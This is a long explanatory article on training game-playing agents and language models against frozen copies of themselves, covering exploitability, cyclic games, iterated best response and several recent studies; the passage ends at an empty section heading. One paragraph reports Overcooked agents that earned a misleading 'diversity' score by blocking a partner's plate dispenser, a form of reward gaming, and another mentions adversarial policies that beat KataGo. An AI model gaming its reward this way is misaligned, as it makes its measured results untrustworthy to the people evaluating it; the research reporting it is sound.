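# Training against frozen copies of oneself, and the incentives it creates

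## What it means to train against a frozen copy

Self-play methods train an AI system by having it compete against some version of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) counts both copies of the current system and its past versions as opponents, and attributes some of the best-known results in Go, chess, poker and video games to self-play. In one common form, the opponent is a saved copy that has stopped learning. Developers now use related methods to train language models against their own earlier answers, and some proposals for supervising AI systems have copies of one model debate each other.

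Most self-play is a kind of reinforcement learning. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward it can expect. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions or a language model chooses its words. A snapshot is a copy of the policy saved at one moment of training. For a neural network, this means storing the weights (the numbers that training changes) and keeping them fixed from then on. The snapshot no longer learns, but it still plays, and its play may still be random or depend on what it has seen during the game.

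### Samuel's checkers program

The first clear case of training against a frozen copy is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of board features. One term, the advantage in pieces, stayed fixed. The program chose sixteen others from a list of 38, and it learned by changing their weights and replacing weak terms with new ones.

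Samuel first tried to have the program learn while playing both sides of the board, but found these attempts "relatively unsuccessful". He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout each game. When the game ended, a neutral part of the program determined which player had done better. If Alpha had won, or was ahead when play stopped, Beta took over Alpha's scoring system. If Beta had done better, Alpha received a black mark. After three black marks (the usual setting), the program set the coefficient of the leading term in Alpha's scoring system to zero. Samuel made this change drastic because he pictured learning as a search for the highest point in a landscape with many lesser peaks, where Alpha could get stuck.

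Alpha learned by comparing the score it had given a position with the score it computed a move later, after looking further ahead. The result of the game determined only whether Beta changed and whether Alpha needed a drastic adjustment. Most later systems use the result as the reward, so they directly train the learner to beat the frozen copy.

(Later writers sometimes credit Samuel with the opposite design. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, describe two players that share one evaluation function and update it together. That resembles the attempts Samuel gave up on more than the procedure he adopted.)

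In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It did not improve steadily, winning six of the second seven games but losing five of the last seven. Samuel judged the learning surprisingly fast but "quite erratic and none too stable". He made several fixes, including having Beta copy Alpha only after Alpha had won a majority of games, because a single win might be luck. Alpha then won 18 of the next 28 games, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned against comparing the two records directly because Beta had changed less often in the second series, partly by design and partly because a programming error had disabled the copying for some of the tests. A learner ought to win more often the longer it faces the same opponent, which may explain some of the improvement.

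### The loop

Apart from the details specific to checkers, the method has four steps: saving a copy of the policy, training against it, deciding when another copy should replace it as the opponent, and deciding which copies to keep.

Hernandez and colleagues turned this into a general scheme that covers most self-play methods. It has a store of policies descended from the one in training, a rule for drawing opponents from the store, and a gate that determines which policies enter and leave. Each pass through the training loop draws an opponent, plays an episode (one complete game), updates the learner and runs the gate. Samuel's program fits this scheme, with Beta as the only policy in the store and a gate that admits a copy of Alpha when Alpha wins.

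Recent systems differ in how they save, choose and replace snapshots. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, trained simulated robots to box, fence, wrestle and play air hockey. They saved a snapshot every 2,000 updates, whether or not the policy had improved. They chose the newest snapshot as the next opponent with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and otherwise picked one of the older ones with equal probability. One of the training methods in *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, stores a limited number of snapshots and, once the store is full, replaces old ones at random. The learner plays stored snapshots in only a fifth of its games and its current self in the rest. The poker system in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) has an entry test closer to Samuel's. The current agent plays every member of a fixed-size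 league and replaces the lowest-rated member only if its own Elo rating, a measure of strength computed from results, is higher.

### Why freeze the opponent at all

Playing against a live copy is simpler, and it guarantees an opponent of exactly the learner's own strength. The trouble is that each improvement to the learner also changes the opponent. Rho and colleagues call the result a "continuously moving training objective". A frozen opponent removes the movement, and they show how. Write *s* for the state of the game, *a* for the learner's action and *b* for the opponent's. If the opponent follows a fixed policy π_opp, the chance that the game moves from *s* to a new state *s′* is

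P̃(*s′* | *s*, *a*) = Σ_b π_opp(*b* | *s*) · P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*)

where P stands for the rules of the game and the sum runs over everything the opponent might do. The opponent's choices have been averaged into the environment, like weather. The same averaging works for the reward. What remains is an ordinary problem with a single agent, and nothing in it shifts while π_opp stays put.

This matters because, as Hernandez and colleagues point out, the convergence guarantees of most reinforcement learning algorithms assume a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same distribution of outcomes. Murphy (2025) shows in *Reinforcement Learning* how other learners break this assumption. The transitions one agent sees depend on the other agents' policies, so they change as those agents learn, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

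With a frozen opponent, the drift happens in steps. Between replacements the learner has a well-defined problem to solve, and at each replacement it gets a new one. Whether this is better than training against the current self depends on the game and the training budget. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, learners that trained against their current selves did slightly better than learners that trained against saved checkpoints. The margin was 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points against each of three scripted opponents (43.5% to 40.6% against the hardest). The proposed explanation is that old checkpoints diluted the learning signal when training time was short, and that longer training might favour the more varied opponents. This is a hypothesis, and the differences are small, but the result suggests that a frozen opponent is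 not always an improvement.

### Games, equilibria and rock-paper-scissors

We need a definition of success to judge whether such training works. Game theory provides one, and rock-paper-scissors is enough to explain it. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
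| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, so the column player's payoffs are the row player's with the signs reversed. A policy is a set of three probabilities, one for each move. Suppose a snapshot plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against it, rock earns 0 on average, paper earns ½ − ¼ = 0.25, and scissors earns −0.25. The best response, meaning the policy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents, is therefore to always play paper.

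More generally, let the opponent play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. Then rock earns *s* − *p* on average, paper earns *r* − *s*, and scissors earns *p* − *r*. These add up to zero, so either all three are zero or at least one is positive. All three are zero only when *r* = *p* = *s* = ⅓, so against any other mix, some move wins more often than it loses.

If both players choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, neither can gain on average by changing policy alone. A set of policies with that property, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium, and rock-paper-scissors has only this one. The value of the game is the first player's average payoff at equilibrium, which here is 0.

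An equilibrium policy is useful in a two-player zero-sum game because it secures at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such policies exist for games that can be written as a payoff table. However, an equilibrium policy may score much less than a policy chosen to exploit a particular opponent. Playing rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each averages exactly 0 against the rock-heavy snapshot, while always playing paper would average 0.25.

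Outside two-player zero-sum games, reaching an equilibrium no longer offers this protection. Murphy's example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to implicate the other. At the only equilibrium, both do and each serves three years, though each would have served one year if both had stayed silent.

Training rarely lands exactly on an equilibrium, so researchers need a measure of distance. The usual one is exploitability: how much a best response wins from a policy on average, beyond the value of the game. For a pair of policies π₁ and π₂, with J the first player's expected payoff, Murphy defines it as

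exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ]

The formula averages how much each player would gain by switching to a best response while the other's policy stays fixed. When both players use the same policy in rock-paper-scissors, this average equals what the best response earns against that policy, which is 0 for equal thirds, 0.25 for the rock-heavy policy and 1 for always playing rock. In larger games the best response is hard to find, and researchers often have to train an additional agent to approximate it.

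Beating a snapshot shows more in a transitive game than in a cyclic one. Zhang and colleagues call a game transitive if, whenever policy A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Samuel's gate is enough in such a game, because a learner that beats the latest snapshot also beats everything that snapshot had beaten. In a cyclic game, wins can form a loop. In rock-paper-scissors, always-paper beats always-rock, always-scissors beats always-paper, and always-rock beats always-scissors. A learner could pass Samuel's gate three times in a row and end up with the policy it started from, with an exploitability of 1 throughout.

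### Two questions about the loop

Repeated training of this kind may not reach an equilibrium, even in small games. Hernandez and colleagues trained agents on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors with a memory of the last three rounds, and saved 100 checkpoints. When the agent trained only against its current self, almost every checkpoint alternated between beating and losing to the others, both earlier and later. When it trained against its whole history, most checkpoints beat most of their predecessors. The win rates come from a single run of each method, which the researchers describe as representative. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the familiar problem that when two agents take turns to freeze and adapt, each overfits to its current opponent and forgets how to beat older ones. The classical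 remedy, fictitious play, has each player respond to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Samuel had already expected Alpha to oscillate around a peak before it found a way past Beta, and he cautioned that his games were too few to show that the procedure was stable or would lead to the best weights.

What the loop rewards during training also matters, because training is finite and the final policy's habits depend on the particular opponents it met. Samuel wrote that his program was "frequently fooled by bad play on the part of its opponent". When Beta blundered, Alpha's position turned out better than Alpha had estimated, and the learning rule credited whatever features were on the board at the time. Samuel therefore made smaller corrections when a position turned out better than estimated than when it turned out worse. This reduced the effect of Beta's mistakes, but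 Alpha still learned from them.

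## What a fixed opponent rewards

When the opponent is frozen, the learner faces a one-player problem, and the policy that earns the most reward is a best response to the snapshot. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives this as an exact result for any number of players, as long as all the others keep fixed policies.

If a snapshot remembers earlier play, its memory is part of the environment's state, and a learner that cannot see that memory has to infer it from how the snapshot plays. Similarly, when training draws the opponent from several snapshots without revealing which one, the learner has to infer which it is facing. According to *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), a learner that remembers the whole game so far can use that record in place of being told the opponent's identity.

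### Moves the copy never makes

In the one-player problem, the opponent's probabilities act as weights. If the copy often makes a particular mistake, the learner has many chances to exploit it. A move the copy never makes has weight zero, as does everything that could follow it, so the learner gains nothing from preparing an answer.

Training against a fixed opponent can leave much of a policy undetermined, even in Kuhn poker, a game with only three cards. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Either player may bet one more chip, and the other must then match it or fold. One of the practice opponents in *AlphaExploitem* never bets and folds to every bet. The best response is to bet on every hand, which wins one chip each time, while an equilibrium policy wins an average of 0.14. But a learner that trains against this opponent never faces a bet, so its reward does not depend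 on how it would respond to one. Averaged over the two seats, a best response to the learner wins a third of a chip per hand if the learner happens to call every bet, and five sixths if it happens to fold to every bet.

The reward for beating a fixed opponent gives an agent no reason to be unpredictable. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) notes that there is always a best response to fixed opponents that involves no randomness. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium depends on randomness, a best response can therefore be very easy to exploit. Many training algorithms add a small bonus for varied choices, but this is separate from the reward for winning.

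### A slightly biased copy

Suppose a snapshot plays rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Against it, rock earns 0 on average, paper 0.1 and scissors −0.1, so the best response is to play paper every time, and the snapshot's exploitability is 0.1. A learner that adopts this response beats its past self on average, but it loses every round to an opponent that always plays scissors, so its exploitability rises from 0.1 to 1.

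A learner that plays paper with probability *y* and scissors with probability *z* has an expected score of 0.1(*y* − *z*) against this snapshot. Moving a given amount of probability from scissors to paper raises its expected score by the same amount, however predictable the learner has already become. The table shows a learner that starts as a copy of the snapshot and moves in a straight line towards always playing paper.

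| Distance moved | Rock / paper / scissors | Earned against the snapshot | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% / 30% / 30% | 0 | 0.1 |
| One sixth | 33% / 42% / 25% | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| Half | 20% / 65% / 15% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| All | 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.1 | 1 |

The first sixth of the shift makes the learner slightly harder to beat, because it removes the excess of rock. After that, each 0.01 the learner wins from the snapshot adds 0.11 to its exploitability, but the reward doesn't indicate when this change occurs.

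An agent that beats its past self is therefore not necessarily harder to beat. A player that always chooses paper wins 40% of its rounds against the snapshot and loses 30%, so over enough rounds it would pass a gate like Samuel's and could start the cycle from paper to scissors to rock.

Poker researchers faced the same problem when they built programs to exploit particular opponents. *StratFormer* (2026) warns that a best response can be highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong. In self-play, the learner trains against the snapshot itself, so it doesn't depend on a model that could be wrong, but later opponents may play differently from the snapshot.

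One remedy is the restricted Nash response, in which the learner prepares for an opponent that follows the known policy with probability *p* and otherwise plays whatever hurts the learner most. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) describes *p* as a measure of confidence in the model of the opponent. At *p* = 0 the learner plays an equilibrium policy, and at *p* = 1 it plays a full best response. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives 0.95 and 0.99 as typical values. In the 40/30/30 example, the learner plays rock, paper and scissors equally until *p* reaches five sixths. At 0.95 it plays one third rock and two thirds paper, which earns 0.067 and has an exploitability of one third. That is two thirds of the best response's winnings and a third of its exploitability. At 0.99 the learner always plays paper,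 which is the full best response.

### Who you practise against

Trained agents show a similar trade-off. In *Alpha-Kitten*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained agents for the two-player card game Exploding Kittens against a pool of their own snapshots and 30 fixed outsiders. The outsiders included a random player, a rule-based player and agents produced by other algorithms. Two of the training recipes differed only in that one required at least 40% of opponents to be drawn from the outsiders. The agents trained with this minimum were the hardest to beat for all four outside opponents in the tests (the random player, the rule-based player and two language models). But in a playoff among the 20 strongest agents from all the recipes, with 2,000 games per pair, they finished 17.7th on average.

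The language models had not been in the training pool, so the agents had learned more than how to exploit particular opponents' errors. Perhaps weak players make many of the same errors. This recipe would have ranked first against outside opponents but near the bottom against other trained agents.

### Language models against frozen copies

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested language models on a repeated game of hide-and-seek. In each round, both players choose one of two actions. If the actions match, the seeker gains a point and the hider loses one, and the reverse happens if they differ. A player who flips a fair coin every round averages 0 against any opponent.

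In one experiment, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model they had already fine-tuned on examples of good play. The model played 20 matches of 50 rounds in each role against a frozen copy of itself. The researchers then updated it 300 times on those games, rewarding it for predicting the copy's move and for choosing the right reply. The table gives its average score per 50-round match after this training.

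| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift: repeats an action that worked, otherwise switches | +26.9 | +27.2 |
| ToM2: an algorithm that models how its opponent learns | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.4: a much stronger language model | −11.9 | −10.4 |

The model did very well against the simplest opponent, but against GPT-5.4 it would have done better choosing its moves by coin flip. It lost 11.9 points over 50 rounds, so its exploitability as seeker is at least about 0.24 points a round. The good scores can't be attributed entirely to training against the frozen copy, because the earlier fine-tuning had included games against win-stay, lose-shift.

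Xie and colleagues also ran three rounds of this training, each time freezing the latest version as the next opponent. They found no reliable gain against ToM2. When the final model played itself, the seeker took 17 points a match from the hider, compared with 6.8 before these rounds. A hider that flipped a coin would have lost nothing on average, so the model had apparently become more predictable as hider, at least to itself.

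A copy can still be the best available training partner. In *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025) compared partners for another small model, Qwen2-7B, in six games including Connect Four, Nim and Kuhn poker. The partners were a random player, the model itself, and a search program at six levels of strength. The researchers measured how often each move in each position led to a win, then trained the model to prefer moves that won more than half the time.

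Before training, the model won 57% of its games against the random player and between 5% and 35% against the search program, depending on the program's strength. Mismatched games tended to be repetitive and gave the model fewer moves to learn from, and games against strong partners contained few good moves. Self-play produced the largest and most balanced set of data, and the best results. After self-play training, the model's average win rate against four test opponents rose from 32% to 50%, and its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 28% to 55%. Enlarging the data from the weakest search program to the size of the self-play set made the results worse, so quantity alone does not explain the difference.

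These gains were uneven too. The trained model still won only 11% of its games against the strongest search program, and its win rate against the random player in Kuhn poker fell from 39% to 35%. When the researchers repeated the training against earlier versions, performance slipped slightly in the third round. They attributed the drop to overfitting.

In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, a study of a card game, some learners trained only against a scripted player called Smart. They did worse than learners that trained against their current selves, even when the test opponent was Smart. A best response to Smart would have scored at least as well against it as any other policy, so the training had not found one. The proposed explanation is that self-play provides weak opponents early and stronger ones later. A fixed opponent determines which policy would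 earn the most, but to find that policy, the learner also needs games that it sometimes wins and sometimes loses.

### When exploiting weak play is the aim

The poker agent *AlphaExploitem* is designed to win more from weak players than an equilibrium policy would. It reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. It trained against a league of strong past versions, a wider store of its own frozen copies, and a set of hand-made weak players with fixed styles, such as raising on almost every turn or folding nearly everything.

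The main tests used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards, and measured winnings in big blinds (the standard unit of betting) per hand. Against the weak players from training, the agent won 1.10 per hand. An agent that trained only in the league won about 0.5, and an equilibrium policy won about 0.41. Perfect best responses to the training players would have averaged about 1.5. Against weak players it had never met, the agent won 1.16. Without the record of earlier hands, it won only 0.54 against the training players and 0.52 against the new ones, so about half of its winnings came from adapting to the opponent.

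Training against many fixed opponents avoids part of the problem with always playing paper. The agent does not know which opponent it has drawn, so it is rewarded for identifying the opponent from how it plays and then exploiting it, rather than for settling on one best response.

The agent also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium policy, which the researchers present as evidence that exploitation had not reduced its basic strength. That test can miss serious weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper breaks even against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, but its exploitability is 1. The weak players were also mostly unchanging, whereas a real opponent could play badly at first to invite exploitation and then exploit the response, as *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* describes.

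### Games that are not zero-sum

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent raises its own reward by lowering its opponent's, but in a cooperative game, where the players share a reward, lowering a partner's reward also lowers its own. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, point out that ordinary self-play in cooperative games leaves agents brittle because they learn to avoid a partner's weaknesses instead of exposing them. Adding an adversary that is rewarded for making its partner fail may not fix this, because the adversary can simply ruin the game for both players, which the researchers call self-sabotage.

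In a small example, one player chooses A or B and the other chooses C, D or E. Both do well if they choose A and C, or B and D. If the second player chooses E, both get −1 whatever the first player chooses. An adversary in the second role always chooses E, so the first player learns nothing, because its choice doesn't change the score.

The same thing happened in Overcooked, a cooking game for two cooperating players. Earlier methods tried to produce varied teams by rewarding agents for scoring well with their own partner and badly with agents from other teams. One such method produced agents that scored 240 with their own partner and 1.25 with others. The agents got the low score by standing in front of the plate dispenser so that a partner from another team could not finish a dish, although the gap looked like evidence of very different strategies.

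The researchers solve this by requiring an adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out E but still allows D against a partner who plays A, because D is a best response to B. The partner can then protect itself by mixing A and B equally. In a two-player zero-sum game, the requirement changes nothing, because the most damaging policy is already a best response to the victim.

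To enforce the rule, the researchers train the adversary only to maximise its own reward, but pair it with a partner called a manipulator. The manipulator learns to play so that the adversary, by cooperating with it, picks up habits that clash with the victim's. In Overcooked, this exposed a weakness in a frozen policy that had scored 240 in self-play. The policy relied on both cooks moving around each other clockwise. When it played with an adversary that moved anticlockwise, which is also a sensible way to play, the two blocked each other and scored 4.6.

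## Training only against the latest snapshot

The simplest way to repeat the loop is to finish training against one snapshot, save the result, and make it the next opponent. This is iterated best response. If π₀ is the starting policy, π₁ is a best response to π₀, π₂ is a best response to π₁ alone, and so on. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) study a looser version they call self-play, in which each new agent only has to beat the last one by some margin.

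In rock-paper-scissors, the procedure never settles. Starting from the 40/30/30 snapshot, the policy becomes always paper, then always scissors, then always rock, and then the cycle repeats. In this cycle, each policy beats the one before it but loses to the one two rounds back. Yet a developer who kept the last three snapshots and picked one at random before each game would be playing the equilibrium.

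The same thing happens in Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide coins among several areas and whoever wins more areas wins the game. With ten coins and three areas, there are 66 possible divisions. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) computed exact best responses and found that the policy was still fully exploitable after every round. Any fixed division loses to one that takes two coins from the largest pile and adds one to each of the others. Choosing at random among equally good responses made the learner somewhat harder to exploit, but it still showed no improvement over time.

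Balduzzi and colleagues also trained agents on Blotto using four methods with the same training budget. The final agent from self-play did worst. The other three methods trained agents against mixtures of past agents and kept every agent they produced. When the researchers also kept every self-play agent, self-play slightly outperformed two of the three.

### When beating the last copy is progress

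Write φ(*v*, *w*) for how well agent *v* does against agent *w*, with positive numbers for wins. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if every agent has a rating *f* such that

φ(*v*, *w*) = *f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)

In such a game, an agent that beats the latest snapshot has a higher rating than that snapshot, so it beats all the earlier ones by even more. Training could even use the same opponent throughout, because the agent that does best against any one opponent is the one with the highest rating.

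Replacing the opponent matters in practice because win rates level off. In the Elo model, the probability that *v* beats *w* is 1/(1 + e^(−α(*f*(*v*) − *f*(*w*)))), where α sets the scale. A small gain in rating raises this probability about 25 times as much when the players are equal as when *v* already wins 99% of games. A learner that is much stronger than its opponent therefore gets almost no signal. Training against the latest snapshot suits these games because a fresh opponent restores the signal, and learning to beat it also improves the learner's chances against all the others.

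This definition is stricter than the ordinary one, which concerns only who beats whom, not by how much. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show that rating systems can misrank players because of this difference. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. A is the best player, but if every pair plays equally often, Elo puts B first because B wins more games in total. An entry test based on Elo ratings, like the one in *AlphaExploitem*, could misrank players in this way even in a game without cycles.

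### The transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. Each agent's rating is its average payoff against the whole population. The transitive part is the difference between two agents' ratings, and the cyclic part is the remainder, in which every agent's wins and losses cancel out.

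Here is an example with three agents. Counting a draw against itself, A averages 0.1, B averages 0 and C averages −0.1.

| Match | Full game | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| B against C | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| C against A | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

A learner that can only choose among these agents goes from C to B to A and then back to C, replacing the highest-rated agent with the lowest-rated. If A instead beat C by 0.1, the cyclic part would still be 0.3 in each match, but the learner would stop at A. A cyclic part keeps the learner going around only when it is large enough to make a lower-rated agent beat a higher-rated one.

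The ratings are averages over a population, so the split depends on which agents are in it. Without C, the game between A and B is entirely transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that looks worse than another may belong to a cycle whose remaining members nobody has found yet.

Their standard example of a purely cyclic game is the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, with coordinates measured from the centre, and the payoff is

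φ(*v*, *w*) = *v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁

This is the product of the two agents' distances from the centre and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from *v* to *w*. An agent beats everyone less than half a turn anticlockwise from it and loses to everyone on the other side. Three agents evenly spaced around the centre form a game of rock-paper-scissors. The agent at the centre draws with everyone and is the equilibrium.

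Moving *w* to the opposite point of the disc reverses the sign of the payoff, so a learner that gains against one agent loses the same amount against the agent opposite. The best response to an agent on the rim is a quarter turn clockwise from it, so iterated best response returns to its starting point after four rounds.

Cycling is harder to notice when the learner moves less between snapshots. Suppose each snapshot is on the rim, 10 degrees clockwise from the last. The newest one beats the previous 17, draws with the 18th, and loses to the 17 before that. A developer who tested it against only the last ten snapshots would see what looked like steady progress.

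Bertrand and colleagues prove that a disc game is cyclic only if the players surround the centre, and is otherwise transitive. Cebra and Strang (2024), in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, find a similar result for a much wider class of games. If payoffs change smoothly with an agent's traits, they are almost linear among very similar agents, and a linear payoff is transitive. As the spread κ of the population shrinks, the transitive part typically shrinks in proportion to κ² and the cyclic part at least as fast as κ⁴ (both measured as average squares). However, if the population is gathered around an equilibrium in the interior of the trait space, cycles can persist no matter how similar the agents are. Neighbouring snapshots are usually similar, so a lack of cycles among them is weak evidence that the game as a whole has none.

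### The spinning top

Most real games combine differences in overall strength with cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the balance between the two changes with skill. They picture a game's strategies stacked by overall strength, with the width at each level representing the amount of cycling. The stack is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, and near the top. It is widest in the middle, where many styles of similar strength form cycles.

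Part of the argument is a proof that very long cycles exist. Suppose each player can send the other *n* bits through its moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. Then for any pattern of wins and losses among 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down), the game contains strategies that produce it. Roughly, two strategies identify themselves to each other with their early moves, then play to the result the pattern requires. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody trying to win would play these strategies, and the theorem does not show that cycles become rarer among the strongest strategies.

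Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents per game, mostly by running search programs at different strengths and with different random seeds. Some of the programs tried to lose. The researchers then found an equilibrium among the agents, grouped the agents it used into a cluster, removed them, and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster means many agents are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. In the real games they tested, including Go on a small board and Connect Four, the clusters were largest at intermediate strength. In Blotto, they kept growing as the agents got stronger.

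Games between humans have a similar shape. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, analysed over a billion online chess games and found the most cycling at Elo ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, and less above and below that range. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess).

If this account is right, a single snapshot is a poor opponent at middling skill, where the learner needs to face many styles to be sure of improving. Simple self-play should work better for a learner that starts near the top, for example because it first imitated experts or searches ahead. Czarnecki and colleagues tested the first prediction with a population that began with the weakest agents. At each step they replaced its oldest member with the weakest available agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled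 in all the real games, while populations above a critical size almost always reached the strongest agents. This is a harsh test, since a real training algorithm may find a stronger response than the weakest winning one.

A result from Go counts against relying on the narrow top, because strong players may form an orderly ranking among themselves and still lose to a much weaker player that exploits a specific weakness. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries that beat the superhuman program KataGo in over 97% of games, even though the adversaries lost to human amateurs.

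### Taking small steps instead

A full best response is the largest step a learner can take before the opponent changes. At the other extreme, the opponent changes after every small update, as when a learner plays its current self. This avoids the jumps from paper to scissors to rock, but it doesn't generally lead to the equilibrium.

In the disc game, the direction that most improves a learner's score against its current self is at right angles to the line between the learner and the centre. With infinitely small steps, the learner circles the centre at a constant distance. With finite steps, it also drifts outwards, because each step follows a straight line off the circle. If each step is a tenth of the distance to the centre, a lap takes about 63 updates and leaves the learner 37% further out. Steps a tenth as large reduce the drift to about 3% per lap.

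*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It covers learning rules in which each player favours the actions that have earned the most so far, with a penalty that keeps its choices from changing too abruptly, including common forms of gradient-based learning. Suppose two such players learn continuously in a zero-sum game that has an equilibrium in which both use all their actions. One measure of their distance from equilibrium then stays constant, and almost every path their policies can take returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The average of their play over time still approaches equilibrium. The policies themselves can settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it involves no randomness.

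One rule in this family, multiplicative weights, raises each action's probability at a rate that depends on how much more the action earns than the average. When a learner uses this rule against its current self in rock-paper-scissors, the product of its three probabilities never changes. Starting from 40/30/30, it moves around a small loop, with an exploitability between about 0.06 and 0.11. Iterated best response from the same start has an exploitability of 1 from the first round on. With small steps the learner still cycles here, but if it starts near the equilibrium, it doesn't become much easier to beat.

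This protection weakens over time when the steps are finite. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) shows that learners tend to move away from equilibria in which players use all their actions, and that they infinitely often come arbitrarily close to abandoning some action. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends the result for multiplicative weights to almost all zero-sum games, although its main theorem does not cover standard rock-paper-scissors. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), players who learn from randomly sampled moves also end up near the extremes of their strategy space. These theorems concern simple learning rules that keep a probability for each action, so they are at most a guide to what neural networks do.

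### Iterated best response in Diplomacy

Anthony and colleagues tested iterated best response in Diplomacy, a much larger game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and reveal their orders simultaneously. They used the version without negotiation and started from a network trained to imitate human games.

Computing exact best responses in Diplomacy is infeasible, so the researchers approximated them. On each turn, the program sampled candidate moves for one player and possible moves for the other six, then chose the candidate with the highest estimated value across those samples. A network then learned to imitate these choices. Iterated best response sampled the other players' moves from the latest policy, while a variant based on fictitious play sampled them from a randomly chosen earlier checkpoint.

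The table gives the average score of one agent against six copies of another. A win scores one point, and survivors share the point if the game runs out of time, so identical agents would average 1/7, or 14.3%. DipNet is an earlier program that imitates human players.

| One agent | Against six DipNet | Against six iterated best response | Against six fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.3% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
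| Iterated best response | 23.3% | 13.6% | 12.6% |
| Fictitious play | 20.4% | 15.3% | 13.5% |

The fictitious-play variant had a small advantage when the two methods played each other, but iterated best response did better against DipNet. Both had clearly learned more than how to beat their own past versions. Against six copies of Albert, a rule-based program that neither had trained against, they scored 66% and 69%, compared with 42% for DipNet. A second fictitious-play variant, which trained its network to imitate the average of all past responses, scored only 7.0% against six agents trained by iterated best response.

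Anthony and colleagues also looked for cycles by playing the checkpoints from each run against one another. Nearly every checkpoint beat all the earlier ones, even in iterated best response, where each had trained only to beat the one before. But the final agents were still easy to exploit. The strongest exploiters won 48% of games against six copies of an agent. The best exploit the researchers found changed little during training, although exploiters limited to a few samples of the agent's play became less successful.

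The researchers attribute the surprising success of iterated best response to the randomness in its approximate best responses, which keeps the policy from becoming fully predictable. Starting from human play may also have helped, as the spinning-top account would predict, although that account is about two-player zero-sum games. The Blotto experiments support the first explanation, since iterated best response made no progress with exact responses but did much better with sampled ones. Even with sampling, it generally ended further from equilibrium than training against opponents sampled from all past policies.

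## Answering the average of all past play

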